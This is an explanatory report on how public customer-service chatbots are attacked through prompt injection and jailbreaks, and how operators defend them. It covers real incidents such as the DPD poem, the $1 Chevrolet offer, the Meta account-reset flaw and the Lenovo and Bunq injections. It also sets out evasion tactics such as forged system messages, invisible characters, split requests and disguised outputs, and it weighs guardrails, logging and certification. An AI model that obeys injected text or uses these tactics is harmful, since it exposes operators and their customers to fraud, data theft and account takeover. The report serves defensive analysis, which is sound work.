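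Visitors also learn from each other. In the contest with 464 participants, some attack strategies worked across 21 of the 41 scenarios and on several families of model. The hundredth attempt on a public chatbot may therefore come from somebody who has just read a working example online, and that person's chance of success has little to do with the average over the first 99. The formula shows why a 1% failure rate is not small when attempts take little effort, but it can't predict when a particular chatbot will fail.

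The success rate also depends on the setting in which a model is used. VentureBeat reported that all 200 attempts against Claude Opus 4.6 failed in a restricted coding environment, although attacks often succeeded when the same model was operating a screen. An operator therefore needs to test its own chatbot with its own prompt and tools.

### From test results to incidents

None of these rates is the share of real conversations that go wrong. The expected number of successful attacks in a year is roughly

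conversations × share of conversations that contain an attack × chance that an attack succeeds.

Laboratory tests estimate only the share of attacks that succeed. Suppose the council's chatbot has 100,000 conversations a year, one in 500 contains an attack, and 5% of those attacks succeed. That makes ten successful attacks a year, or one in every 10,000 conversations. These inputs are invented, and it is difficult to find a real figure for how many conversations contain an attack, because operators who search their logs will miss some. For example, forged messages did not appear in the plugins' dashboards, and the operator could find them in the model supplier's logs for only three of the eight flawed plugins. The share of conversations that contain an attack can also jump overnight if a screenshot of a misbehaving chatbot spreads.

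Attacks may succeed less often in real use than in tests, because testers pick difficult cases on purpose. OpenAI built its fixed jailbreak test from prompts designed to defeat its earlier models, and warns that those models' results do not represent real traffic. It also ran its jailbreak tests without the classifiers and other safeguards that protect its public products. TechRepublic likewise notes that the prompt-injection figures for GPT-5.6 are not the probability of a breach in a live system.

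The success rate may also be higher. A model's maker tests it with every message correctly labelled. Kaya and colleagues point out that when a website lets visitors forge system messages, attacks fall outside the conditions in which the model learned to resist them, so even a model with an excellent result against direct attacks in its maker's tests has little protection there.

Finally, a success rate counts every success equally. In the water-bottle experiment, a malicious link sent to an entire company counted the same as a few lines of Python. The Python would cost the shop a fraction of a penny, while the link could give a criminal a way into its systems.

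## What an attacker can gain, and who is harmed

What an attacker can gain from a chatbot depends on what the chatbot can access. Every chatbot produces text, so every operator faces the harm that text alone can cause. A chatbot can leak or change records only if it has access to them, and many public chatbots don't. The table starts with the harms that need the least access.

| What the attacker gets | What must be true of the system | Who mainly bears the harm |
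|---|---|---|
| Offensive or absurd text under the operator's name | The chatbot composes its own wording | The operator |
| The system prompt | The prompt contains something sensitive or useful to an attacker | The operator |
| Free use of a paid model | The model can do more than the job requires, and the operator pays for its use | The operator |
| An apparent promise or price | A reader could take the answer for the operator's word | The operator, and anyone who honestly relies on the answer |
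| Other people's data | The chatbot can retrieve records that the visitor has no right to see | The people in the records |
| An action through a tool | The chatbot can change or send something, and no other check stops an improper request | The people whose accounts, records or inboxes it affects |

### Text under the operator's name

In January 2024 Ashley Beauchamp, a classical musician, was trying to trace a parcel through the delivery company DPD's chatbot. BusinessLIVE (2024) reported that Beauchamp gave up trying to get a customer-service phone number from it and asked for a poem about bad chatbots. The chatbot wrote one about a useless chatbot named DPD. According to *AI chatbot calls itself ‘useless,’ writes elaborate poem about its shortcomings* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2024), it also called DPD "the worst delivery firm in the world" and swore when Beauchamp asked it to, just after saying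 that it was not allowed to.

DPD blamed an error after a system update and immediately disabled the AI part of its chat. The chatbot seemed to be back online by the following Monday, four days after Beauchamp posted the exchange. DPD was embarrassed and lost a few days' use of a feature, and neither report gives a figure for lost business. The poem did not harm Beauchamp. The parcel was still missing, but only because the chatbot provided poor customer service, which was Beauchamp's original complaint.

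An attacker can embarrass an operator by getting its chatbot to write something it shouldn't. This can happen with any chatbot that composes its own wording, but not with one that only selects answers written by staff. The attacker may want a laugh, an audience or revenge for poor service. *Shh, Don't Say That! Domain Certification in LLMs* (Emde, Paren et al., 2025) mentions a meal-planning tool that attracted wide press coverage because it produced toxic recipes when users entered toxic ingredients. Those users knew what they had typed, but somebody else might enter a dangerous combination by mistake. When a prank exposes a fault that could also hurt honest users, the operator needs to fix the fault even if it doesn't mind the prank.

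The financial cost of embarrassment is hard to estimate. *Emerging Risks and Mitigations for Public Chatbots* (Stanley and Lettie, 2024), from the US non-profit research organisation MITRE, examines 52 incidents in which the output of a chatbot or similar system caused or could have caused harm. Most or all of them damaged the credibility of the organisations involved. The only measured loss it cites is an 8% fall in Google's share price after an advertisement for its Bard chatbot contained a factual error. Nobody had manipulated Bard, so the figure can't be used to estimate what a parcel company loses when a user gets its chatbot to write a rude poem.

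### The system prompt

Kaya and colleagues found that attackers can often obtain system prompts. The harm depends on what the operator put in them. A visitor who extracted the council's prompt would learn that the chatbot should answer only from council pages and otherwise give the contact centre's number, which is information the council could publish itself. The leak would be serious if a developer had put a password or the details of an unannounced policy in the prompt.

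A prompt can also help an attacker plan a more serious attack, especially if it names the chatbot's tools and data sources. *Pwn the Enterprise*, a 2025 summary of research by the security company Zenity, describes such an attack on customer-service agents built with Microsoft's Copilot Studio. The attacker finds the agents on the internet, gets them to reveal their knowledge sources and tools, and then tries to extract the data. The researchers found more than 3,500 such agents. The same disclosure would not help an attacker get anything more from a chatbot that has no tools and only public documents.

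### Free use of a paid model

In December 2023 Chris White, a software engineer, was looking at electric cars on the website of a Chevrolet dealership in Watsonville, California. The chat window said "powered by ChatGPT". To see how general the chatbot was, White asked it for a Python script and got one, according to Business Insider's *A car dealership added an AI chatbot to its site* (2023). He posted screenshots, and within hours someone else had copied them to X, where they went viral. The Deep Dive's *A Car Dealership in California Is Using ChatGPT for Customer Support* reported that one Threads user recommended using the chatbot to avoid paying $20 a month for ChatGPT.

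People can misuse a customer chatbot as a substitute for a paid AI service when a general-purpose model runs behind a narrow service and the operator pays for every answer. In *Váš firemní chatbot může pracovat pro hackery*, a recent article on the Czech news site Lupa.cz, Brejlová warns that this is still possible with simple chatbots.

Using a public chatbot for free help with unrelated tasks mainly costs the operator money, but at a large enough scale it also deprives other people of the service. A few visitors who want help with their homework cost a council almost nothing. Suppose instead, with invented figures, that a program sends 200,000 requests over a weekend and each answer costs half a penny. The bill is £1,000. The council can set a spending limit, but if the program uses it up, residents with real questions about their bins can't use the chatbot.

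### Apparent promises and prices

While White's screenshots were spreading, other people tried to use the Watsonville chatbot against the dealership. VentureBeat reported that Chris Bakke, a developer, told it to describe every answer as a binding offer, however ridiculous the question, and then got it to accept $1 for a 2024 Chevrolet Tahoe. The car's starting price was $58,195, though WardsAuto gives the base price as $53,659. The dealership refused to honour the deal, so it did not lose a car.

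Fullpath, which supplied the dealership's chatbot, shut it down on that site for a while, and other dealerships disabled theirs after similar pranks. Shoppers who would have asked the chatbot about a brake light or a service appointment had to phone instead.

Horwitz (2023), in *What Really Happened When Fullpath's ChatGPT Chatbot Went Viral*, counted 3,000 attempts to make the chatbot produce something silly, of which 99% failed, and hundreds of attempts to hack it, all of which failed. Horwitz is Fullpath's chief executive and had an incentive to present the episode as a success, but Business Insider's reporter saw some of the logs and confirmed that the chatbot had often refused. Horwitz also told the reporter that the chatbot never disclosed confidential dealership data.

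If the count is right, about 30 attempts succeeded, and a handful of screenshots were enough for worldwide coverage. When the harm is embarrassment, the first good screenshot does most of the damage. Cutting the success rate from 1% to 0.1% would have left about three successes, which might still have been enough to produce the same coverage. The same cut would matter much more if each success exposed a different customer's record.

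Stanley and Lettie list unintended deals and commitments as a separate category of risk. A false price can do more harm than a rude poem because an honest customer who relies on it when booking can lose money. Bakke, by contrast, supplied the absurd terms himself and had no reason to think the dealership meant them.

### Other people's data

A chatbot can leak personal records only if it can retrieve them. One that answers only from public web pages cannot disclose a resident's council tax account, whatever a visitor types. Residents are at risk when the chatbot can search all the records and only its instructions limit which ones it shows to each visitor. A visitor who overrides those instructions can then obtain any record the chatbot can retrieve.

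Microsoft had described how the consulting firm McKinsey used a Copilot Studio agent for customer service. In 2025, researchers at Zenity built a replica of that agent, connected it to a test version of Salesforce, where companies keep customer records, and attacked it with prompt injection. CX Today's *A Customer Service AI Agent Spits Out Complete Salesforce Records* reported that the agent returned complete records. The researchers say they could extract everything available to the agent, including the entire customer database.

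No customer lost any data, because the records were in a test system. Microsoft paid the researchers $8,000 and fixed the problem, and the researchers say the injection they used no longer works. An attacker who used different wording might still succeed against an agent with the same access.

Criminals are also interested in prompt injection. The Center for Internet Security's *Prompt Injections* (2026) warns US state and local governments that attackers are already testing it as a way to steal sensitive information and gain access to systems. The warning is based on public reporting, and it is better evidence of what attackers intend than of how much they have stolen.

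### Actions through tools

The largest case of real abuse began in spring 2026. In March, Meta announced that it was extending its AI support assistant to all Facebook and Instagram accounts, with the power to reset passwords. According to 404 Media's *Hackers Simply Asked Meta AI to Give Them Access*, hackers then took over Instagram accounts by asking the assistant to link the accounts to a new email address. These claims coincided with takeovers of accounts belonging to the Obama White House, the cosmetics chain Sephora and the Chief Master Sergeant of the US Space Force.

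Meta explained the mechanism to state officials in its *Incident Notification* (2026). A user who could not log in could ask the assistant to send a password reset link. The system failed to check that the email address the user gave was the one registered to the account, so a stranger could receive the link, choose a new password and log in. Two-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity, stopped the login on accounts that used it.

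The Next Web's *Hackers asked Meta’s AI chatbot to hand over Instagram accounts* reported that hackers advertised stolen account names for sale. The owners lost control of their accounts, and whoever took one over could read its private messages, date of birth and contact details. Meta said it did not know what information, if any, the intruders had looked at. According to the Office of the Maine Attorney General's *Data Breach Notices* (2026), the breach began on 17 April, was discovered on 31 May and affected 20,225 people.

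Whittaker (2026), in *Meta confirms thousands of Instagram accounts were hacked*, reports that at least 20,225 accounts were hacked. In a letter to Nebraska, Meta counted 37 users there but called that an upper bound, because some of them may have reset their own passwords. The same caution probably applies to the total. Even if half the resets were legitimate, about 10,000 people would have lost control of an account.

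Willison (2026) thought that this attack hardly qualified as prompt injection, and blamed the decision to let a support chatbot hand over an account in a single step. The hackers did not need a story or a false announcement, because the assistant had no effective rule for them to override. Meta says that the AI tool worked as intended and that the bug was in separate code. Meta has an interest in saying so, but its account is consistent with how the attack worked. If Meta is right, a model that resisted every injection would have sent the same links.

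The assistant was a confused deputy in Hardy's sense. It had authority over every account, and a stranger could choose which account it acted on. With a working check on the email address, even a thoroughly manipulated assistant could have sent the link only to the account's owner.

Less powerful tools can also hurt people outside the conversation. Many chatbots offer to email the visitor a transcript. Intigriti's *Hacking AI customer service agents* explains how Inti De Ceukelaire, a security researcher, showed at the DEF CON conference in 2026 that such a feature can be used to send fraudulent email. Some of the chatbots did not properly check who was contacting them. De Ceukelaire forged the sender's address on a message to pose as a genuine customer, then got the chatbot to write a phishing email and send it to someone else.

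A feature that emails chat transcripts is dangerous if a stranger can choose both the text and the recipient, even though it looks harmless in a list of tools. In a demonstration, the email came from the company's real support address, so a recipient who checked the sender would have found nothing wrong. According to Heaton (2026), in *Your chatbot can email people on your behalf. Who checked that?*, companies paid De Ceukelaire more than $50,000 for findings from a few weekends of testing customer-service chatbots.

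### Who the victim is

Users who deliberately get a chatbot to say something rude, as Beauchamp did by asking for a rude poem, are not victims of what it says. The operator may suffer embarrassment or a small bill, but it chose to run the chatbot and can weigh those harms against the benefits. The Instagram users, however, lost their accounts through conversations that they took no part in and that most of them could not have known about.

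How much risk an operator can reasonably tolerate depends on this difference. The council's risk owner can decide on the council's behalf that a useful service justifies an occasional limerick about the mayor. Accepting on residents' behalf the risk that a stranger will read their records is much harder to justify, because the residents would suffer the harm, have no say in the decision and may never use the chatbot.

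A chatbot's bad answer can harm people who did not ask for it, and a screenshot is the simplest way for it to reach them. A visitor could make a council's chatbot announce that a polling station has moved, crop out the instructions that produced the answer, and post the rest. A resident who believes it may go to the wrong place and miss the vote. The DPD and Chevrolet screenshots were obvious jokes, but people could take a plausible false answer seriously.

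Anyone can forge a screenshot of a chatbot's answer by editing the web page in their own browser, which takes less effort than a successful injection. But a real answer is harder to deny because other people may be able to reproduce it, and a council that has called the screenshot fake will look worse if they do. The harm a real answer adds over a forged one is probably small for a shop and larger for a public body whose answers people use to vote, claim benefits or respond to an emergency.

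Another exception is the customer who attacks by accident. A fraudster might publish a block of text and promise that pasting it into a shop's chatbot unlocks a discount. A customer pastes it while logged in, not knowing that it is designed to make the chatbot look up their details and put them into the address of a link or an image on the fraudster's server. If the chat window loads images automatically, the fraudster can receive the details without the customer clicking anything.

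Limiting the chatbot to the logged-in customer's own records does not prevent this attack, because the fraudster wants those records. The attack works only if the chatbot can access private information and the chat window displays links or images from arbitrary sites. If the chatbot has no access to customer accounts, the pasted text could still produce a misleading answer or a link to a fraudulent site, but it could not collect stored details.

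Stored conversations are the best-documented exception. In August 2025 researchers at Cybernews tested Lena, the customer-service chatbot of the computer maker Lenovo. Security Boulevard's *Flaw in Too-Trusting Lenovo Chatbot Could Have Let Hackers In* (2025) reported that a single message of about 400 characters made Lena produce an answer containing code that a web browser would run. Lenovo's system saved the conversation, so the code would also run in the browser of any support employee who opened it.

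The code could then capture the employee's session cookies, the small files that keep a person logged in to a website. With those, an attacker might enter the support platform as that employee. In Cybernews's account, which the AI Incident Database reproduces, the attacker only had to ask for a transfer to a human agent to get the code to the employee. Operators add that transfer to help customers when the chatbot fails. The researchers demonstrated the weakness and told Lenovo, which took steps to protect its systems. The reports do not describe any criminal use of the weakness.

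Indirect injection can also put an attacker's text in the answer to an ordinary question. In *How we helped Bunq secure their financial AI assistant*, Vissers and Van hamme (2026) describe a proof-of-concept attack at Bunq, a bank with more than 20 million customers. Their security company, Blue41, sells protection against such attacks. They sent a customer €0.02 with instructions in the payment's description field. When the customer asked the bank's assistant about recent transactions, the assistant read the description, and its answer could become a personalised phishing message that the customer had good reason to trust.

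A visitor may also want the text to help them hurt somebody else. Stanley and Lettie treat information that enables malicious acts as a separate category. A person who gets a council chatbot to explain how to make a weapon is happy with the answer, and the future victim has no part in the conversation. The chatbot adds to the danger only if the person could not easily get the same help elsewhere, which depends mostly on how well the model's maker has trained it to refuse.

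### Liability for what a chatbot writes

An operator may also worry that it will have to honour whatever a visitor gets its chatbot to write. The best-known ruling on a chatbot's answers is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small claim decided by the Civil Resolution Tribunal in British Columbia, Canada. It concerned an ordinary error by the chatbot, not an attack.

After Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, Moffatt went to Air Canada's website to book a flight from Vancouver to Toronto. The chatbot answered that a customer who had already travelled could apply for a reduced bereavement fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue. It linked to a page with the airline's actual policy, which did not allow applications after travel. Moffatt paid $1,630.36 for flights there and back and applied within the 90 days, but the airline refused the reduced fare.

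The tribunal treated the claim as negligent misrepresentation. Moffatt had to show that Air Canada owed a duty of care, that its statement was untrue or misleading and made negligently, and that Moffatt reasonably relied on it and lost money as a result. Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. Christopher Rivers, who decided the case, called this "a remarkable submission". The chatbot was part of Air Canada's website, and the airline was responsible for everything on the site.

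Rivers also found the reliance reasonable, because a customer has no reason to know that one part of a website is accurate and another is not. The tribunal ordered Air Canada to pay C$812.02: C$650.88 in damages and the rest in interest and fees.

The ruling carries limited legal weight. Business Law Today points out that it is not a court decision. Hedley (2024), in *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, a message to a mailing list for legal scholars, called it a low-level decision with a rather superficial analysis. McMillan's *A Word of Caution* notes that it is unclear whether the chatbot used AI. The ruling's reasoning is still easy to apply to a language model, because it depends on whose website the answer appeared on, not on how the software produced it.

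Somebody who manipulated the chatbot would struggle to pass the same test, mainly because they would have to show reasonable reliance. Moffatt asked a sincere question and had no reason to doubt the reply. Bakke had told the Chevrolet chatbot to accept anything, so its acceptance gave him no information about what the dealership was willing to do. A loss would also be hard to show, because the tribunal aimed to put Moffatt in the same position as if the false statement had never been made, and Bakke would not have had a Tahoe for $1 without the chatbot's statement either.

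To get the car, a buyer would need to show there was a contract. Courts in common-law countries generally ask what a reasonable person would have understood the other side's words to mean, and a reasonable person would not think a dealer meant to sell a new car for a dollar. Business Insider's reporter wrote that the offer was not legally binding. The reporter is very likely right, but this is a journalist's judgment, and *Moffatt* did not deal with a manipulated answer.

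Less extreme cases could be harder to judge. A customer might argue with an airline's chatbot for ten minutes, exaggerate a little and finally get a promise of a refund. People haggle with human staff in much the same way, and a company may have to keep the resulting promise. *Moffatt* does not settle how persistent a customer would have to be before relying on the answer became unreasonable.

An operator would also need evidence of the manipulation. Moffatt produced a screenshot of the chatbot's answer, while Air Canada gave the tribunal no information about how its chatbot worked. A dishonest claimant could produce a screenshot that leaves out the earlier messages that manipulated the chatbot. The claimant has to prove the claim, but an operator without a full log would have little evidence to rebut it.

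*Moffatt* also leaves open what happens when an honest person relies on an answer that someone else manipulated, for example in a shared conversation. That reliance might be reasonable, and the dispute would then depend on whether the operator owed the person a duty of care and whether reasonable care includes protecting the chatbot against a known kind of attack. The tribunal based Air Canada's duty on its commercial relationship with a customer, so it did not decide what a council owes a resident who asks a free question. Nor did it decide how far a disclaimer would help; Air Canada tried to rely on its contract terms but never produced them.

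The requirement of reasonable reliance would not protect Meta from the owners of the hijacked accounts. Their complaint would be that Meta let strangers into their accounts, so they would not need to claim that they believed the chatbot. Such claims fall under the law on negligence, data protection and breach notification, and *Moffatt* has little bearing on them.

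## What defences remove and what they leave

Filters make an attack on a chatbot less likely to succeed, and limits on the chatbot's access to records and tools reduce the damage if one does. A careful operator uses both, but they fail in different ways and burden honest users to very different degrees.

Suppose the council now lets residents sign in to its chatbot and book a new collection when the crew misses a bin, and has added every common defence. A visitor asks the chatbot to rebook a missed brown bin and, in the same message, to write a short Python program. The message has to get past a sign-in page, a rate limit, an input check and a router before it reaches the model. The model's answer then goes through an output check and into a log.

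### Sign-in and rate limits

*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) recommends authenticating users because it makes misuse harder. Signing in also ties any abuse to an account that the council can suspend. But it doesn't stop a genuine resident who decides to attack, and the council can't sensibly require an account from somebody who only wants to know when the tip opens.

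A rate limit caps how many messages a visitor can send. If each attempt has an independent 1% chance of success, a visitor allowed 20 messages a day has an 18% chance of succeeding at least once on the first day and a better than 50% chance by the end of the fourth. The limit also caps the bill if somebody uses a program to send messages. But it barely slows a visitor who arrives with wording that already works, and each extra account or network address brings a fresh allowance. If the council counts messages by network address, it may also lock out everyone in a library that shares one connection.

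### The input check

The simplest input check is a list of forbidden phrases. David C advises operators to be wary of such lists because there are infinite ways to rephrase an attack. A list matches characters, but the model responds to meaning, so a visitor can make the same request in different words. *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes attackers who put invisible characters between the letters of a word, so that the list misses it but a person still reads it normally. Software can strip out those characters, but it can do little about a visitor who recasts the request as a scene in a novel and uses no forbidden word.

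Lists also flag messages from honest people. A resident who writes "please ignore my previous message, the crew has been" uses nearly the same words as the best-known attack.

Most operators would therefore use a classifier, a model trained on examples of attacks and honest messages. It can recognise attacks whose wording is not on any list, but it can also learn to flag honest messages because they contain particular words. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) tested several guardrails on honest prompts that contained words typical of injection. One guardrail, Granite, wrongly flagged 1.77% of prompts with one such word and 10.62% of those with three. Two others flagged none. *HiveTraceGuard-Pro* (2026) describes six rounds of extra training data and one change of training objective for a single guardrail. When the guardrail caught more disguised attacks, it also tended to block more honest messages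 that looked disguised, and when it blocked fewer of those messages, it tended to miss more attacks.

A more flexible guardrail is an LLM that receives the visitor's message and is told to classify it. The visitor's text can influence this verdict just as it can influence a chatbot's answer. The operator can restrict the guardrail to replying "allow" or "block", which stops a visitor from using it for anything else, but the reply can still be wrong. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues accept that such detectors make attacks harder, since an attacker has to deceive two systems, but Nasr and colleagues found that a single text can often deceive both.

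Checking messages one at a time leaves another gap, because harmful intent may emerge gradually over a conversation in which no single message looks suspicious (*HE-Guardrail*, 2026).

*Helping Customers in Distress* (Atreya, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) describes how the bank NatWest combined several of these checks. Its chatbot questions customers who report fraud and sends them to the right team. A commercial filter from Amazon looks for harmful and manipulative content, and the bank's own rules block requests for unauthorised products, questions about internal processes, and messages that are not in English. Testers' attacks on the chatbot included forged conversation histories. The bank then changed its guardrail prompts and input handling and replayed the same attacks, and the system rejected the forgeries. An operator can therefore fix the weakness that Kaya and colleagues found in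 website plugins. Blocking other languages is more doubtful for a council, because it would turn away a resident who asks in Polish about bin collections.

### Routing and retrieval

A router sorts messages by type, so that different software can handle a report of a missed bin collection, a general question and an off-topic request. It doesn't need an LLM for every message. *Efficient Out-of-Scope Detection in Dialogue Systems via Uncertainty-Driven LLM Routing* (Zaera, Popa and colleagues, 2025) starts with a lightweight classifier that a company already uses for tens of thousands of interactions a day, and passes only the uncertain cases to an LLM. *RCSB PDB AI Help Desk* (2026) describes a chatbot for scientists who deposit protein structures in a public archive. A small LLM call turns away sales pitches, job applications and spam before the system searches for documents. Questions that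 the documents don't cover go to staff.

The council's router would stop a plain request for a Python program. The visitor's message is harder to stop because half of it is a genuine request. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues note that a classifier which makes one decision for the whole message may allow all of it because part of it is relevant. The council could split the message into separate requests first, but that would probably need another LLM.

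Routers also have trouble with requests that are close to the permitted subject. Shaheen and Mendelson (2026), in *Domain Restriction via Multi SAE Layer Transitions*, tried to recognise out-of-scope text from a model's internal activity, and found it substantially harder when the text differed from permitted text only in its precise topic. A question about whether a neighbour is breaking the law by filling someone else's bin is very close to a permitted question about bins, but it asks for legal advice, which the council forbade. The council is likely to care more about this question than about a limerick on the mayor, which is much further from the permitted subject.

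The pages that retrieval fetches on missed collections are public, so they contain no secrets. However, the model can still write Python, because it learned how in training and doesn't need those pages.

The risk of hostile instructions in the council's own pages is low, partly because the council could find out who wrote them. An operator with a very large collection might still screen it automatically, but screening can interfere with legitimate retrievals. The layered defence in *Securing AI Agents Against Prompt Injection Attacks* (2025) interfered with 5.7% of them, mostly where honest text read like instructions, and a council's website consists largely of instructions to residents.

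### Generation and the output check

At the generation stage, the council relies on the model's training and its system prompt, and small changes to the prompt can help. Besides the reminder described earlier, Lei and colleagues tried asking the model to restate the user's question in its shortest form before answering, which removes some of the disguise. GPT-5's refusals of disguised out-of-scope questions rose from 63% to 75%, and it still accepted 98% of in-scope questions. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite's refusals rose from 37% to 71%, but its acceptance of in-scope questions fell from 97% to 82%.

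A defence's effect on legitimate questions can also depend on the user's language. With the reminder, a model from the French company Mistral accepted 19% of in-scope questions in Hindi, down from 67% without it. In English, the reminder slightly raised the acceptance rate. A public body that tested only in English would have adopted the reminder without noticing the drop in Hindi.

The output check examines the answer before the visitor receives it. Its advantage is that it can detect a Python program however the visitor asked for it. A simple rule against code in answers would probably block the code requested in the second half of the visitor's message, but it might also discard the useful half of the reply.

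Visitors can respond by disguising their question or getting the model to disguise its answer. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) studied these tactics at Anthropic, using jailbreaks that sought help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Some attackers split a forbidden question into pieces and scattered them through computer code, so that the input check found nothing. Others had the model call chemicals "food flavorings" or answer in riddles, so that the output looked innocent without the question. Disguises also make the model less useful to the attacker. Two attacks that split up the request and disguised the output cut Claude Opus 4's accuracy on hard science questions from 74% to 32% in one case and 49% in the other.

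Cunningham and colleagues then replaced the separate checks with one classifier that reads each answer together with the conversation that led to it. Red teamers had found 13 serious weaknesses in 695,000 queries against the separate checks. They found two in 226,000 queries against the single classifier, a little under half the rate. An operator can use the same approach to enforce its own scope rules, but it has to pay to run a larger classifier on every answer.

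Displaying the answer word by word also makes it harder to check. Checking the whole answer first makes residents wait, but if the council checks the words as they appear, a visitor may have taken a screenshot of the first half of a bad answer before it is cut off.

### Logs and monitoring

David C recommends logging enough to identify suspicious activity, which may mean the model's full input and output and every tool call. Attackers usually have to refine an attack, so a run of failed tool calls can reveal one before it works. Zhang and colleagues would also search the logs for text that imitates the markers between parts of a prompt, and for messages with unusually many tokens for their length.

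Monitoring can find attacks that the guardrails miss. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (2026) describes a guardrail that the Chinese security company Sangfor ran for its clients. Between April and June 2026, monitoring found several kinds of message that the guardrail had missed, including requests rewritten in classical Chinese or mathematical symbols, and messages on subjects it didn't yet cover, such as gambling. Although the guardrail's training data held about 200,000 records, Sangfor needed six more versions to deal with what monitoring found in those three months.

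A log helps against a visitor who needs fifty attempts, but hardly at all against one who can do permanent damage in a single attempt, because it can't undo anything. It also stores whatever residents have typed about their health, money or neighbours, so it needs protection too.

### What filtering costs honest users

Suppose a chatbot has 1,000,000 conversations of one message each, and 1,000 of them are attacks. Its filter catches 95% of attacks and wrongly blocks 1% of honest messages. These figures are invented, but a filter with these rates would sound effective.

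| | Blocked | Let through | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks | 950 | 50 | 1,000 |
| Honest messages | 9,990 | 989,010 | 999,000 |
| Total | 10,940 | 989,060 | 1,000,000 |

The filter misses 50 attacks and blocks 9,990 messages from honest users. Only 950 of the 10,940 blocked messages, about 9%, are attacks. If the operator automatically suspended everyone the filter blocked, more than nine in ten of them would be innocent.

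The reason is that attacks are rare. If a is the share of messages that are attacks, c the share of attacks the filter catches and f the share of honest messages it blocks, then the share of blocked messages that are attacks is

ac / (ac + (1 − a)f).

If 0.1% of messages are attacks and a filter catches 95% of them, it must wrongly block fewer than about 0.095% of legitimate messages before most of the messages it blocks are attacks. If it wrongly blocks 1% of legitimate messages, catching every attack would raise the share of blocked messages that are attacks only from 8.7% to 9.1%.

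Measured false-refusal rates vary widely. The table adds results from *GuardrailAgent* (2026) and *PGuard* (2026) to those from Cunningham and colleagues and *HE-Guardrail*. It applies each rate to the 999,000 honest messages in the example.

| Guardrail | Source | Messages | Share blocked | Honest users refused in the example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's weapons classifiers | Cunningham and colleagues | A month of live traffic | 0.05% | About 500 |
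| Llama Guard 4 | *GuardrailAgent* | Honest test messages | 0.1% | About 1,000 |
| PromptGuard | *GuardrailAgent* | Honest test messages | 0.6% | About 6,000 |
| Llama Guard | *HE-Guardrail* | 1,805 honest test messages | 1.83% | About 18,300 |
| OpenAI Moderation | *GuardrailAgent* | Honest test messages | 2.2% | About 22,000 |
| PGuard, several versions | *PGuard* | Honest live traffic | 3.69–5.05% | 36,900–50,400 |

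The figure for Anthropic's classifiers includes deserved refusals, so the false-refusal rate is lower. Anthropic's previous published system had refused 0.38%. However, these classifiers detect a narrow and unusual kind of content, whereas a filter for "anything that isn't a council service" must learn a much vaguer boundary. A low rate may also mean that a guardrail lets too much through. *HE-Guardrail* reports rates of 0.06% and 0.17% for two other guardrails and attributes them to permissive detection rules.

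A detector's false-alarm rate on one kind of text also doesn't carry over to another. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (2026) found that a detector from the company Protect AI wrongly flagged 0.5% of web pages and 1.2% of emails, but 30.1% of harmless tool results in one test and 66.9% in another. Because a task usually involves several tool results, the 30.1% rate would have stopped 69.1% of tasks. Nasr and colleagues beat a detector from the same company more than 90% of the time, so a detector that blocks a lot of harmless text can evidently still be easy to fool.

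Suppliers often quote accuracy, which combines missed attacks and false refusals in one figure. NatWest's input guardrails were over 98% accurate. If half the test messages were honest, the guardrails could have refused anywhere from almost none to nearly 4% of those honest messages.

If a second filter's errors were independent of the first's, only two or three of the 1,000 attacks would pass both, but refusals of honest users would nearly double, to about 19,900. The errors are unlikely to be independent if the two filters learned from similar examples. Cunningham and colleagues avoid most of the extra refusals by having their first classifier escalate messages instead of refusing them. It flagged about 5.5% of traffic for a stronger check, which refused less than 1% of what it received. Their first classifier reads the model's internal activity, and its errors overlap less with those of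 an ordinary classifier. The council can't usually read the internal activity of a model it rents, but it can send doubtful messages to a stronger check or to a person.

### A bound that holds for any message

The evidence for all these filters comes from tests, which can't cover an attack that nobody has tried. Emde and colleagues propose domain certification, which gives a mathematical limit that holds whatever the visitor types.

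Let F be a set of forbidden answers. Write M(y|x) for the probability that the system gives the exact answer y to the message x. The system has a domain certificate at level ε if

M(y|x) ≤ ε for every message x and every answer y in F.

Their algorithm, VALID, gets there with two models. L is a capable general model. G is a small guide model, trained only on text from the permitted subject, which never receives the visitor's message. L proposes an answer y that is N tokens long. The system accepts it if

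L(y|x) ≤ 2^(kN) × G(y),

where k is a strictness setting that the operator chooses. In words, L's probability for the answer may exceed G's by a limited factor for each token. If the answer fails, L proposes another, up to T times in all, and after that the system declines to answer.

The limit follows in two steps. L(y|x) is the chance that L proposes y on a given try, and the system can return y only if that chance is at most 2^(kN) × G(y). Over T tries, therefore,

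M(y|x) ≤ T × 2^(kN) × G(y).

The visitor's message x doesn't appear on the right-hand side, so no wording can raise the limit. A visitor who gets L to write a forbidden answer almost every time only makes the answer more likely to fail the check.

Emde and colleagues illustrate the check with a model L that gives each token a probability of 0.1. G gives each token 0.05 when the answer is on the subject and 0.01 when it isn't. With k set to 2, L's probability can be up to four times G's per token. The on-subject answer passes because L's probability is twice G's for each token, and the off-subject answer fails because it is ten times G's. With one try, the limit on the probability of an off-subject answer of ten tokens is (4 × 0.01)¹⁰, or about one in 100 trillion.

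The limit is less reassuring than it looks because it applies to each exact answer separately. Emde and colleagues suggest that an operator who handles ten requests a second and could tolerate one forbidden answer a year should aim for an ε of about 10⁻⁹. At about 315 million requests a year, that meets the target for one particular limerick about the mayor, but it doesn't ensure this for all possible limericks together, because their probabilities add up. They acknowledge that the total over F, the set of forbidden answers, is impractical to compute, and they certify the worst case in a finite sample from it.

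The method also withholds many good answers from honest users. In a test on medical questions, a setting chosen only to separate good answers from off-subject ones rejected 99% of the off-subject answers and 1% of the good ones. To certify an ε of 10⁻⁵ with a single try, the system had to reject 15% of good answers. At that rate, the chatbot in the filtering example would refuse about 150,000 people. The score on a standard medical test, counting only correct answers that the system would release, fell from 73.4% without certification to 66.7% at 10⁻⁵ and 47.7% at 10⁻¹⁰. Allowing more tries recovers some of the good answers but loosens the limit in proportion to the number of tries.

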